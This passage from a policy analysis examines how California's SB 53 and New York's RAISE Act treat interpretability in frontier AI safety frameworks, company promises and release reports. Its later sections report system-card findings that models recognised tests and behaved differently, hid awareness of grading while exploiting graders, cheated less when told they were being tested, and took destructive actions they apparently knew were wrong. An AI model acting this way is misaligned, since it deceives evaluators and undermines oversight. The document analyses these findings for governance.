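By September, the bill had lost most of this detail. The committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, describes a bill in which companies explain how they "approach" each topic and publish summaries of their assessments. The phrase "testing procedures" was gone, as were the passages on reproducibility and limitations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, said they appreciated the change in the level of detail. In July, the Chamber's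 coalition had complained that published details could help attackers and warned that a developer might become "beholden" to a technique in its published protocol after a better one came along.

| Document | What it asked for on testing | What it contained on looking inside models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Assess critical harm before release, with outside audits of compliance | Nothing |
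| California Report (June 2025) | More public information about tests before release | A citation of Amodei's essay, and a remark on inspecting open weights |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | A detailed description of the testing procedure, and repeatable records | Nothing |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | Testing procedures in specific detail | Nothing in the bill; the committee noted that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed models |
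| SB 53 in September 2025 | The company's approach to assessing risk, and summaries of results | The same remark by the committee |

The lost detail probably matters more for interpretability than the missing word. Under the July text, a company that relied on a probe to rule out deception would have had to describe the probe as part of its testing procedures. A company that relied on the model's outputs alone would have struggled to list the limitations of its assessment without admitting that the model might have recognised the tests.

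### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares mature interpretability research to an MRI scan for AI models and states Anthropic's goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei thought it was too early for a law to require such scans because it was unclear what the law should tell companies to do. The essay proposes requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. Amodei added that Anthropic had already suggested disclosure of safety practices to California's working group.

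In its later proposals, Anthropic kept the general disclosure duty but dropped the reference to interpretability. In July 2025 the company published a transparency framework, which the committee cited when it added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53. Under that framework, large developers would publish their safety policies and a system card summarising their tests and results. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards, arguing in part that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

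In its letter of support for SB 53, quoted in the September analysis, Anthropic welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The letter covers the bill's main duties but does not mention interpretability. But in its public endorsement that month, Anthropic said developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. Such a rule would probably have covered some interpretability work, but only where a company counted it as a test, evaluation or mitigation.

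Anthropic hasn't explained the omission. It may have thought that "safety practices" already covered interpretability. It may also have seen that a clause about its best-known line of research would look self-serving in a bill that would also apply to its competitors.

### The case for naming it

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, contains much of the argument for naming interpretability but doesn't draw that conclusion. It compares AI with tobacco and oil, two industries in which companies publicly played down harms that their own research had revealed. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The report notes that AI companies do not necessarily share those motives. But a company studying its own product still learns things nobody else can, and the public may need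 a law to find them out.

Findings from model internals are an extreme case of this. Outsiders can roughly repeat a behavioural test on a closed model, but they can't look at its activations unless the company lets them. If the company says nothing, a reader can't tell whether it never looked, looked and found nothing, or found something it chose not to discuss.

An experiment Anthropic ran in early 2025 suggests that access to a model's internals can help answer safety questions. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. This doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. But it does show that a reader told only that "a team audited the model"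 is missing an important fact about what the team could see.

Naming interpretability would also make companies easier to compare. In a 2024 index cited in the California Report, major developers averaged 47 per cent for transparency about risks and 31 per cent for transparency about mitigations. General duties to describe an approach may raise those scores without making the answers comparable, since each company decides what to write about. If the law required companies to describe their interpretability work, each would have to give a specific answer, including those that would rather skip the subject.

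Timing is another consideration. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early governance choices are hard to undo, citing the internet's original security flaws as an example. If the first laws treat outputs as the normal evidence of safety, companies will build their compliance departments around behavioural tests, and other methods will be harder to add later. This argument is weaker than the others, because the same reasoning could justify writing almost any promising method into law early.

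### The case against

The most familiar objection to naming a testing method in law is that methods change quickly, as they have in interpretability. In 2024, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the dictionary used in feature analysis, would become a basic tool for checking models. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on these autoencoders' features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it moved most of its effort to other work. That December, the team announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure whether its methods helped.

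By contrast, Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported good results with the same kind of tool in late 2025, using feature-based probes to detect personal information in messages for Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer. A law written in 2024 around feature dictionaries would therefore have backed a method that leading researchers disagreed about a year later. A legislator could avoid this by writing "interpretability" and leaving the techniques open, but without a definition, a company could claim that reading its model's written reasoning counts.

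Researchers themselves also say the evidence is not yet very reliable. The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas example wrote in 2025 that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours of work. Those figures are more than a year old and may well have improved. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. One reason is that while researchers understand only part of what a model computes, failing to find deception is poor evidence that there is none. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, and thought that behavioural methods could not give high confidence either.

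Probes are more mature than circuit analysis. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that existing probes for catching misuse struggled with inputs much longer than those used to train them. Redesigned probes handled these inputs better, and Google has used the results in its Gemini models. This is encouraging for monitoring misuse, because a developer can collect examples and measure how many the probe misses. It is less encouraging for detecting deception, because there are few confirmed cases to test probes on.

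Poor reliability is a good reason not to make companies rely on interpretability or to treat a clean result as proof of safety. If it also justified leaving interpretability out of a disclosure law, it would justify leaving out behavioural tests too. The California Report describes serious weaknesses in those tests, yet both states still require companies to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. Weak evidence may even need more disclosure than strong evidence, since readers have to judge how far to rely on it.

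The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. In its July letter, the Chamber's coalition urged legislators to take competing views within the industry seriously to avoid "granting competitive advantages". A clause on interpretability could give such an advantage to Anthropic, which has built much of its public reputation on this research and whose chief executive proposed the idea. A rival might have spent the same money on better behavioural tests or stricter monitoring of its agents. If the law required developers to report only on interpretability, that rival would look careless next to Anthropic even if its models were safer. Cost is less of a concern, because the fullest duties apply only to large frontier developers, any of which could afford to train a probe.

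### A duty to say whether and how

A legislature could require developers to disclose whether they use interpretability without requiring them to use it. Each large developer would state whether its assessment of catastrophic risk included any examination of the model's weights or activations and, if so, summarise the methods, results and known limitations. A developer that had done no such work could comply in one sentence.

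SB 53's author briefly accepted a similar clause on another subject. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. One of the July amendments to SB 53 would only have required a company to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled. The committee stressed that this was a disclosure requirement and not a mandate. The clause was gone by September, and the committee gave no reason. Its history shows that the drafters were willing to consider a rule that asked a "whether" question, but that such a question was easy to lose when the bill needed to get shorter.

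The narrow duty refers to weights and activations, so it would cover today's probes and whatever replaces them, but not the reading of written reasoning. A legislature would have to revisit it only if researchers found a way to study a model's internals that involved neither weights nor activations, which is hard to imagine.

It also avoids most of the reliability problem, since nobody would have to trust the results. Readers could still take "yes, we examined the activations" as reassurance. Bommasani and colleagues similarly worry that the public may treat ordinary pre-release tests as assurances of safety. Requiring companies to report the limitations along with the results would help, though companies tend to write such passages cautiously and few people read them.

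Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of this kind of information for their own use, so publishing it would take little extra work. They also distinguish general details about risk, which companies can usually publish safely, from specific vulnerabilities, which need more care. A company could say that it runs a deception probe on its internal agents without publishing the examples used to train the probe, and existing redaction rules would cover the rest.

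Disclosure duties can also conflict with the First Amendment, because they compel companies to speak. According to the California Report, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", if the duty is not unduly burdensome. Whether a team recorded activations and what error rate a probe had on a test set are facts, but what a feature means can be a matter of opinion. A clause that required a company to declare whether its model "intends" to deceive would be much easier to challenge than one that required it to report what its researchers measured.

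The competitive objection still partly holds. If companies only had to answer yes or no, a company could look good by fitting one low-effort probe the week before release, while a company that had decided, perhaps correctly, to spend its effort elsewhere would look bad. Most of the useful information would come from asking how a company used its probe. If it had to say which risks the probe addressed and how often it failed, readers could tell a token effort from a serious one.

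A more neutral clause would require every developer to state which kinds of evidence its risk assessment rests on: outputs, written reasoning, model internals or training data. The answers would show which developers did no interpretability work, without the law implying that every company should do it. The rival with excellent behavioural tests could explain why it considered them sufficient. This clause would be close to the July draft of SB 53, which would have obtained much of the same information by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures in specific detail.

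## Company promises about interpretability and when they bind

A large frontier developer's promise to use interpretability is binding if the company includes it in the safety framework it publishes to comply with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic has made several promises to use interpretability since February 2026, but they are in a voluntary policy and a roadmap that are probably not part of its legally enforceable framework. OpenAI's compliance framework doesn't mention interpretability. A company can remove even a binding promise by publishing a new version of its framework with a justification.

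### How a promise becomes enforceable

Both laws require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "Before releasing a frontier model, we will test it with our deception probe." The sentence becomes enforceable as follows:

1. The company publishes the framework. Neither law made it mention the probe, but now it has to do what it wrote.
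2. It must run the probe on each new frontier model before release. A model under the compute threshold probably doesn't count, unless the company has extended its framework to smaller models.
3. If the company changes its mind, it can amend the framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
4. If it releases a model without running the probe and without having amended the framework, the attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

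The attorney general doesn't have to prove harm or intent, because the penalty clauses mention neither, although the severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty. Nobody else can bring the case. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, allows only the attorney general to seek the civil penalty, and the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, creates no private right to sue.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested making it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its own framework, so that enforcement would focus on deliberate misconduct. SB 53 bans such lies but also penalises failures to comply, including unintentional ones.

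The statutes don't settle whether the published framework or the amended one binds a company during the 30-day period. A company could amend its framework internally on 1 March, release a model without the probe on 2 March and publish the new text on 30 March. It would argue that the amended framework already applied on the day of the release. The attorney general could answer that the law describes a single document, which the company must both follow and publish, so the public version governs until the company replaces it. At the very least, the company would need dated records showing that it amended the framework before the release, since a later amendment can't undo a breach.

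A promise can also bind a company without being public. If the company redacts the sentence about its probe, the sentence is still part of the framework. The attorney general could presumably enforce it, but outsiders could not notice a breach.

How firmly a promise binds a company depends heavily on the verb. A company that writes "we will run the probe" breaches that promise if it skips the probe even once. "We run the probe before each release" describes current practice, but it probably binds just as firmly in a document that the company must comply with. "We aim to use interpretability" requires at most a genuine attempt, and "we may use methods such as probes" requires nothing.

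### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a framework for legal compliance separate from an older, voluntary safety policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework that would serve as its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, would remain voluntary. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

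Anthropic's announcement lists what its compliance framework covers, including sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and the protection of model weights, but doesn't mention interpretability. Any commitment to interpretability in the framework itself would be binding. The promises discussed below come from version 3.4 (July) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets that the company has completed, changed or dropped. For OpenAI, the relevant document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

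| Document | Statement | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's roadmap | Alignment assessments will use both interpretability and other techniques | Commitment, within a goal the company could change | Voluntary; retired in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Interpretability should add a meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods | Aim | Voluntary; retired in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | Alignment assessments will meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability | Commitment, summarising other documents | Voluntary |
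| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Risk assessment includes "state-of-the-art evaluations" | Commitment that names no method | Legal framework |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A model that can evade monitoring of its written reasoning belongs in a higher risk tier | Example of a dangerous capability; not interpretability | Legal framework |

OpenAI's document doesn't mention probes or activations either. It comes closest in its three risk tiers for loss of control. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In tier 3, monitoring the model and its written reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A company with a tier 3 model would therefore need evidence beyond transcripts, and activations are an obvious source. The framework doesn't specify that evidence,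 and OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

The phrase "state-of-the-art evaluations" could eventually matter more. If examining activations became the accepted way to test for deception, an attorney general could argue that a risk assessment without it no longer matched OpenAI's description. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a set of evaluations can be state of the art without using every good method. But the company also commits to keeping the framework itself state-of-the-art, and it uses the same document as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code, which has a similar standard for evaluations. It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to tell California that the term excludes interpretability while telling European officials that it's included.

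None of this measures how much interpretability work OpenAI does. Even if it runs probes on every model, it is free to stop at any time because it hasn't promised to run them.

Other large developers also had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute lists versions from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between July and September 2025. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compared the policies of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. Whether any interpretability wording in such a policy is binding depends on whether the company uses that document to comply with the law or has written a separate one.

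### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic completely rewrote its RSP on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

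The revision also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give Anthropic's assessment of the overall danger from its models. The Roadmap sets dated goals for improving safety. The RSP describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will grade itself.

Reactions were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI was also concerned that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blunter commentary on LessWrong, described the policy as largely a list of worries and plans, with little in it that would stop Anthropic from doing what it already thought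 was right.

The roadmap contained the company's most detailed promise about interpretability. One goal, with a target date of 1 October 2026, concerned whether Claude behaves in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants the model to have. Anthropic said it would use both interpretability and other methods in systematic alignment assessments, which examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and would publish the findings. It also said it would test its assessment methods, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

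In this goal, Anthropic says it "will ensure" that the assessments use interpretability, but only that it "will aim" to use it in a way that produces a meaningful signal beyond what behavioural methods provide. A team could keep the first promise by fitting one probe. The aim is harder to meet because interpretability would have to reveal something that the model's outputs don't. Anthropic had high confidence that it could achieve the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because applying these techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

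On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal. In the current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explains that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards feature evidence from it. The tests with deliberately misaligned models were less extensive than planned. Anthropic doesn't directly say in the update whether interpretability had provided the extra signal the company was aiming for. It said it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and as of that date it had not set a new one. Its only specific promise in this area was to keep the public constitution up to date.

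Version 3.4 of the RSP still says Anthropic will perform alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", as part of its plan for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. However, a footnote explains that the column containing this sentence only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans. The fullest statement of this commitment was the roadmap goal that has since been retired. The current roadmap still says the company expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time it has such models, but that passage doesn't mention interpretability.

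### Is the roadmap part of the legal framework?

A prosecutor could use the wording of SB 53 to argue that a company can't take a document out of the law's reach by labelling it voluntary. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. The legislature also found that major developers had already voluntarily established the practice of publishing "frontier AI frameworks", which in 2025 could only have meant documents like the RSP.

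The argument probably fails if the company has a separate framework that complies with the law. SB 53 requires "a" framework that covers the ten topics, and Anthropic has clearly identified which document that is. The RSP also defines catastrophic risk differently, focusing on existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems rather than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It says that Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A court that treated every voluntary safety policy as a legal framework would also discourage companies from publishing such policies. The result would be different if the compliance framework incorporated parts of the RSP or roadmap by reference, because the company would then have promised to follow those parts.

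Even if a court counted the roadmap, most of its interpretability goal would be hard to enforce, because the document warns that its goals can change and Anthropic stated its doubts about achieving them. If Anthropic aimed to find an extra signal and failed, that would hardly be a violation. The attorney general would have a better case if the company had released a model after an assessment that used no interpretability while the goal was in force.

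The ban on false statements is broader because it covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's public statement that its recent system cards all feature interpretability evidence describes how it assesses its models. If that statement were untrue, Anthropic could not defend it on the grounds that the roadmap is voluntary, at least for models above the compute threshold. A promise is harder to call false at the time it is made, but it could be misleading if the company never intended to keep it.

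SB 53 treats plans and reports differently. Anthropic can probably change or miss a voluntary interpretability goal without breaching the law, but lying about whether it did the work would breach it.

### A skipped check

In March 2027, with both laws in force, the company from the deception probe example finishes a new frontier model that it will also sell in New York. A probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't work reliably on another's, so researchers have to refit it and test it again. That takes three weeks longer than planned. A competitor is about to launch, and the company releases its model without the check.

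This is a breach in both states, because the framework said the company would run the probe before release and the company didn't. Running behavioural tests for deception instead would not fulfil that promise, even if they were better tests. Good faith is no defence to this charge, because both statutes limit that defence to statements. A sensible reason for the delay could still reduce the penalty, as could running the probe in April and finding no signs of deception. If the April test gave strong signs of deception in a model that millions of people were already using, the attorney general would have good grounds to ask for a much larger penalty.

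The company has a separate problem if its system card says, "We completed every assessment required by our framework." That statement is false, and it is almost certainly material because the missing check concerned deception. The company might argue that the person who wrote it relied on an internal checklist that wrongly marked the probe as finished. To use this defence, the company must show that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Relying on a normally accurate checklist might well be reasonable. The defence fails if the writer knew about the delay, and the company would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable if nobody looked at the checklist.

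The company could also have said nothing about the probe. The transparency report covers the assessments a company carried out, and neither law explicitly requires it to list the ones it skipped. Saying nothing would probably not add a second violation, unless the rest of the card gave the impression that the deception assessment was complete.

Neither statute explains how to count violations. On a simple count, the silent company has committed one violation in each state and faces a maximum penalty of $2 million in total. The company that made the false claim has committed two in each state, which could cost it $2 million in California and, if the false statement counts as a subsequent violation, $4 million in New York. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the combined $6 million would be about 1.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For the leading developers it would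 be a far smaller share, and perhaps less than they would lose by delaying a release for three weeks.

The penalty clauses also authorize only monetary penalties, so they don't let the attorney general take the model off the market. But both laws preserve remedies under other laws, so a false safety claim could lead to a consumer-protection case or, if investors relied on it, a securities case. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might worry more about such a case than about SB 53.

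### Finding and proving a breach

The state can penalize a company for skipping the probe only if someone notices. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and therefore to happen only in fairly egregious cases.

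Broken promises about interpretability would come to light mostly through whistleblowers. A journalist can test a chatbot for a behavioural safeguard that the company promised, but can't tell from outside whether anyone ran a probe. The researchers who were supposed to run it would know. Breaking a promise in the framework violates the act, so California's whistleblower protection would cover a safety employee who reasonably suspected a breach and reported it. A large developer must also give such employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on its investigation. Interpretability researchers who work on release decisions would probably qualify. Those who do only basic research might not, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

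In its RSP, a voluntary policy, Anthropic says it will commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The company could extend this review to the framework that SB 53 requires, but the law doesn't require it to.

An early dispute over OpenAI shows that compliance can depend on a framework's exact wording. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods.

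The allegation didn't concern interpretability, but a promise to run probes "where relevant" could produce the same kind of argument. The company would say that the probe wasn't relevant to this model, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise using technical evidence that the company controls. California's rule that courts should construe SB 53 liberally doesn't obviously extend to ambiguous wording that a company wrote. A watchdog can't take such a dispute to court under SB 53.

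From January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A reader might learn that employees had raised concerns about broken safety promises, but not which companies or methods were involved. New York's law is not yet in force, so it has no enforcement record.

### The incentive to promise less

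If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by making fewer of them. A developer that commits to a specific interpretability check risks a penalty whenever the check runs late, while a competitor that wrote only that it "uses a range of evaluations" can skip the same work without penalty. ARI argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about the risks from its models because it doesn't consider them important. A company that regrets a commitment can also drop it by publishing an updated policy, even if this makes the public less safe.

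ARI offered New York's RAISE Act as a better model. The version the legislature had passed by then required reasonable safety protocols and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The 2026 amendment removed those rules, so New York's final law has much the same weakness as California's.

Companies made weak promises before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a scoring exercise from December 2025, found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. The median score was 17 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of a framework where interpretability would mostly belong, and the best commitments in the industry set a ceiling of only 39 per cent. The study suggests that these scores may be low partly because methods of risk analysis for frontier AI are still immature.

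A small lapse from 2024 shows how the incentive could work. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its researchers wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. This is one of several occasions it lists on which it fell short of the first RSP (Anthropic, 2026). The next version extended the interval to six months. That was a reasonable response, and the extra three days may have improved the tests. But if a similar deadline appeared in a legal framework, missing it by three days would technically be a violation, and any company's lawyers would have a reason to choose six months from the start or set no deadline.

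The best reply to ARI is that SB 53 makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. Before 2026, a company could delete an interpretability commitment without saying so. Now it must publish the new text and justify any material change. If it gives a false reason, it may also break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic made the same point when it announced its compliance framework, saying the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning these commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Companies also can't avoid the subject of risk altogether, because their frameworks must address all ten topics, and New York requires them to do so "in detail".

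This reply works for a company that would be embarrassed to announce the change. It does little about a company willing to explain it, because nobody has to approve the justification. "We removed the probe because it delayed releases" would satisfy the rule if it were true. The reply also doesn't help when a company has made no promise, or has made one only in a voluntary policy. That is the more serious problem for interpretability, because Anthropic's known commitments are in voluntary documents and OpenAI's legal framework has none.

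It's hard to tell how much of this the law caused. Anthropic gave a different reason for loosening its RSP in February, and it had published voluntary policies long before SB 53 existed. Companies may also be able to publish ambitious goals only because they can keep them out of a legal document. As GovAI's argument about honesty suggests, the public loses little when a company removes a promise it was never going to keep. It loses more when the company would have done the work but is afraid to promise it, because outsiders then can't hold the company to the work or notice when it stops.

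Better drafting could reduce that fear. A company can promise to consider using interpretability on a future model, even though researchers can't guarantee that it will reveal anything new. Its framework could require that, before each release, a named official decide whether to examine the model's activations for signs of deception, record the reasons for that decision and publish a summary. Releasing a model before a probe was ready would then not be a breach, provided that the official had decided to go ahead without it and said so. Anthropic's RSP already has a similar rule for its Risk Reports. If the company departs from a safety measure described in a report, it must track the change and disclose it, usually in the next report. The same rule in a legal framework would be enforceable, and a company could comply with it even when the research went badly.

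## Release reports and findings from inside the model

A large frontier developer releasing a new frontier model has to report an interpretability finding only if the finding was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under its safety framework, and a summary is enough. Anthropic publishes far more than that. Its 2026 system cards include measurements of the model's internals, such as how often recognising a test affected what Claude Mythos 5.2 did. Anthropic began publishing such findings before SB 53 took effect, so the law is probably not why it publishes them. OpenAI, Google and xAI rely mainly on behavioural evidence in their release documents.

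### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts about a new model: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these facts concerns how the model works inside.

A large frontier developer must also include in its release report summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and "other steps" taken to follow its framework. Under section 22757.12(c)(2) of the California code, as Public.Law reproduces it, the developer has to summarise only assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework.

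The report is due when the company deploys the model, or earlier. The New York act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A restricted release can therefore count. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to use in securing their software. Sharing a model with an outside group doesn't count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

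A substantially modified model also needs a new report, but the developer describes in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold could release several updates without a new report.

In *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins reads SB 53 as requiring large developers to conduct catastrophic-risk assessments. The law's text is less direct, requiring a framework that describes how the company approaches such assessments, compliance with that framework, and a summary of the assessments made under it. The firm is probably right in practice, because a company that wrote a framework and then assessed nothing would struggle to defend its conduct. Under either reading, the company chooses how to conduct the assessments.

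### When a finding has to go in

The words "conducted pursuant to" decide whether an interpretability finding is reportable. Suppose the company with the deception probe runs it on a new model, and it responds in 3 per cent of test tasks. The same result could be compulsory or voluntary, depending on how the company used it:

| How the company used the probe | Does it belong in the report? |
|---|---|
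| The framework makes the probe part of the loss-of-control assessment | Yes, in summary |
| The framework doesn't mention probes, but the safety team relied on the result when judging the risk | Probably, because the assessment was still made under the framework |
| The framework promises to run the probe on live conversations as a safeguard | Yes, as one of the "other steps" |
| Researchers ran it for a paper, and the safety team never considered the result | No |
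| A similar probe detected flattery, with no link to catastrophic risk | No |

The third case could matter for Google, which has used its research on misuse probes in its Gemini models. If its framework relied on such a probe for a model above the compute threshold, the release report would have to include at least a brief account of the probe.

The fourth case is the most troubling, because a company could keep bad news out of the report by keeping its researchers away from its risk assessors. The ban on false and misleading statements limits this. A company that wrote "we found no signs of deception" while its researchers had a probe responding in 3 per cent of tasks would be making a misleading claim. The company might answer that whoever wrote the sentence didn't know about the probe. That would help show good faith, but the company would also have to show that the statement was reasonable,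 which is difficult if nobody asked the team studying deception.

A company can satisfy both laws with one system card, and neither law requires it to mark which passages are legally required. A reader therefore can't tell whether a chapter on activations was required or voluntary.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "White-box analyses of model internals". "White-box" means the researchers had access to the model's activations or weights. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which features had a causal effect. The features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

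In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology drew attention to another result from that card. In about 29 per cent of transcripts, the model privately considered the possibility that it was in a test. The institute argued that policymakers should examine what such a model might do when given a difficult goal and weak constraints, as well as what an attacker might ask of it.

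In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests can show that a model deleted files it should have left alone, but they are less good at showing whether it had misunderstood its instructions, which would call for a different remedy. The word "aware" needs some caution, since a feature representing wrongdoing might be active because the situation involves wrongdoing, without affecting the model's choice.

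A review of the same card by Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, says Anthropic found hidden awareness of grading in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding exercises where the model could exploit the grader. In 6 per cent, the model actively exploited it. This awareness was almost always missing from the written reasoning. It affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, rather than the code itself.

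The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has the most detailed measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

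These figures don't measure how often the models recognised a test. A transcript in which the model recognised one but did nothing differently would score between 2 and 5, so the full rate could be well above 43 per cent. cheema complains that the card leaves this unclear. The more serious complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

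The measurement also depends on the tools. Anthropic researchers have built a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions, and they train it by checking whether a second model can reconstruct the activations from the text. A description can pass that check without accurately describing what the model was computing, and a judge that reads the descriptions may add its own mistakes.

An outside experiment that needed no access to the model's internals gives some idea of the missing information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, then repeated the task with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, compared with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used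 a single environment, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it is worrying that the model cheated less when told it was being tested.

### Connecting a finding to the risk conclusion

Anthropic also assesses what it calls alignment risk, roughly the danger from a model's own tendencies rather than from misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, records that the company had judged this risk very low for Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September rated the risk for Fable 5.1 "low rather than very low". The rating remained low for version 5.2, a conclusion that Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

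It's difficult to trace how the white-box findings affected these ratings. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment risk update is in section 2.4 of the 5.2 card and the white-box work is in section 6.6.1, but an assessment can rely on evidence from elsewhere in the document. cheema also credits Anthropic with acknowledging that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. So the findings and the ratings are connected, but readers can't tell what the rating would have been if the 43 per cent had been 20 or 70.

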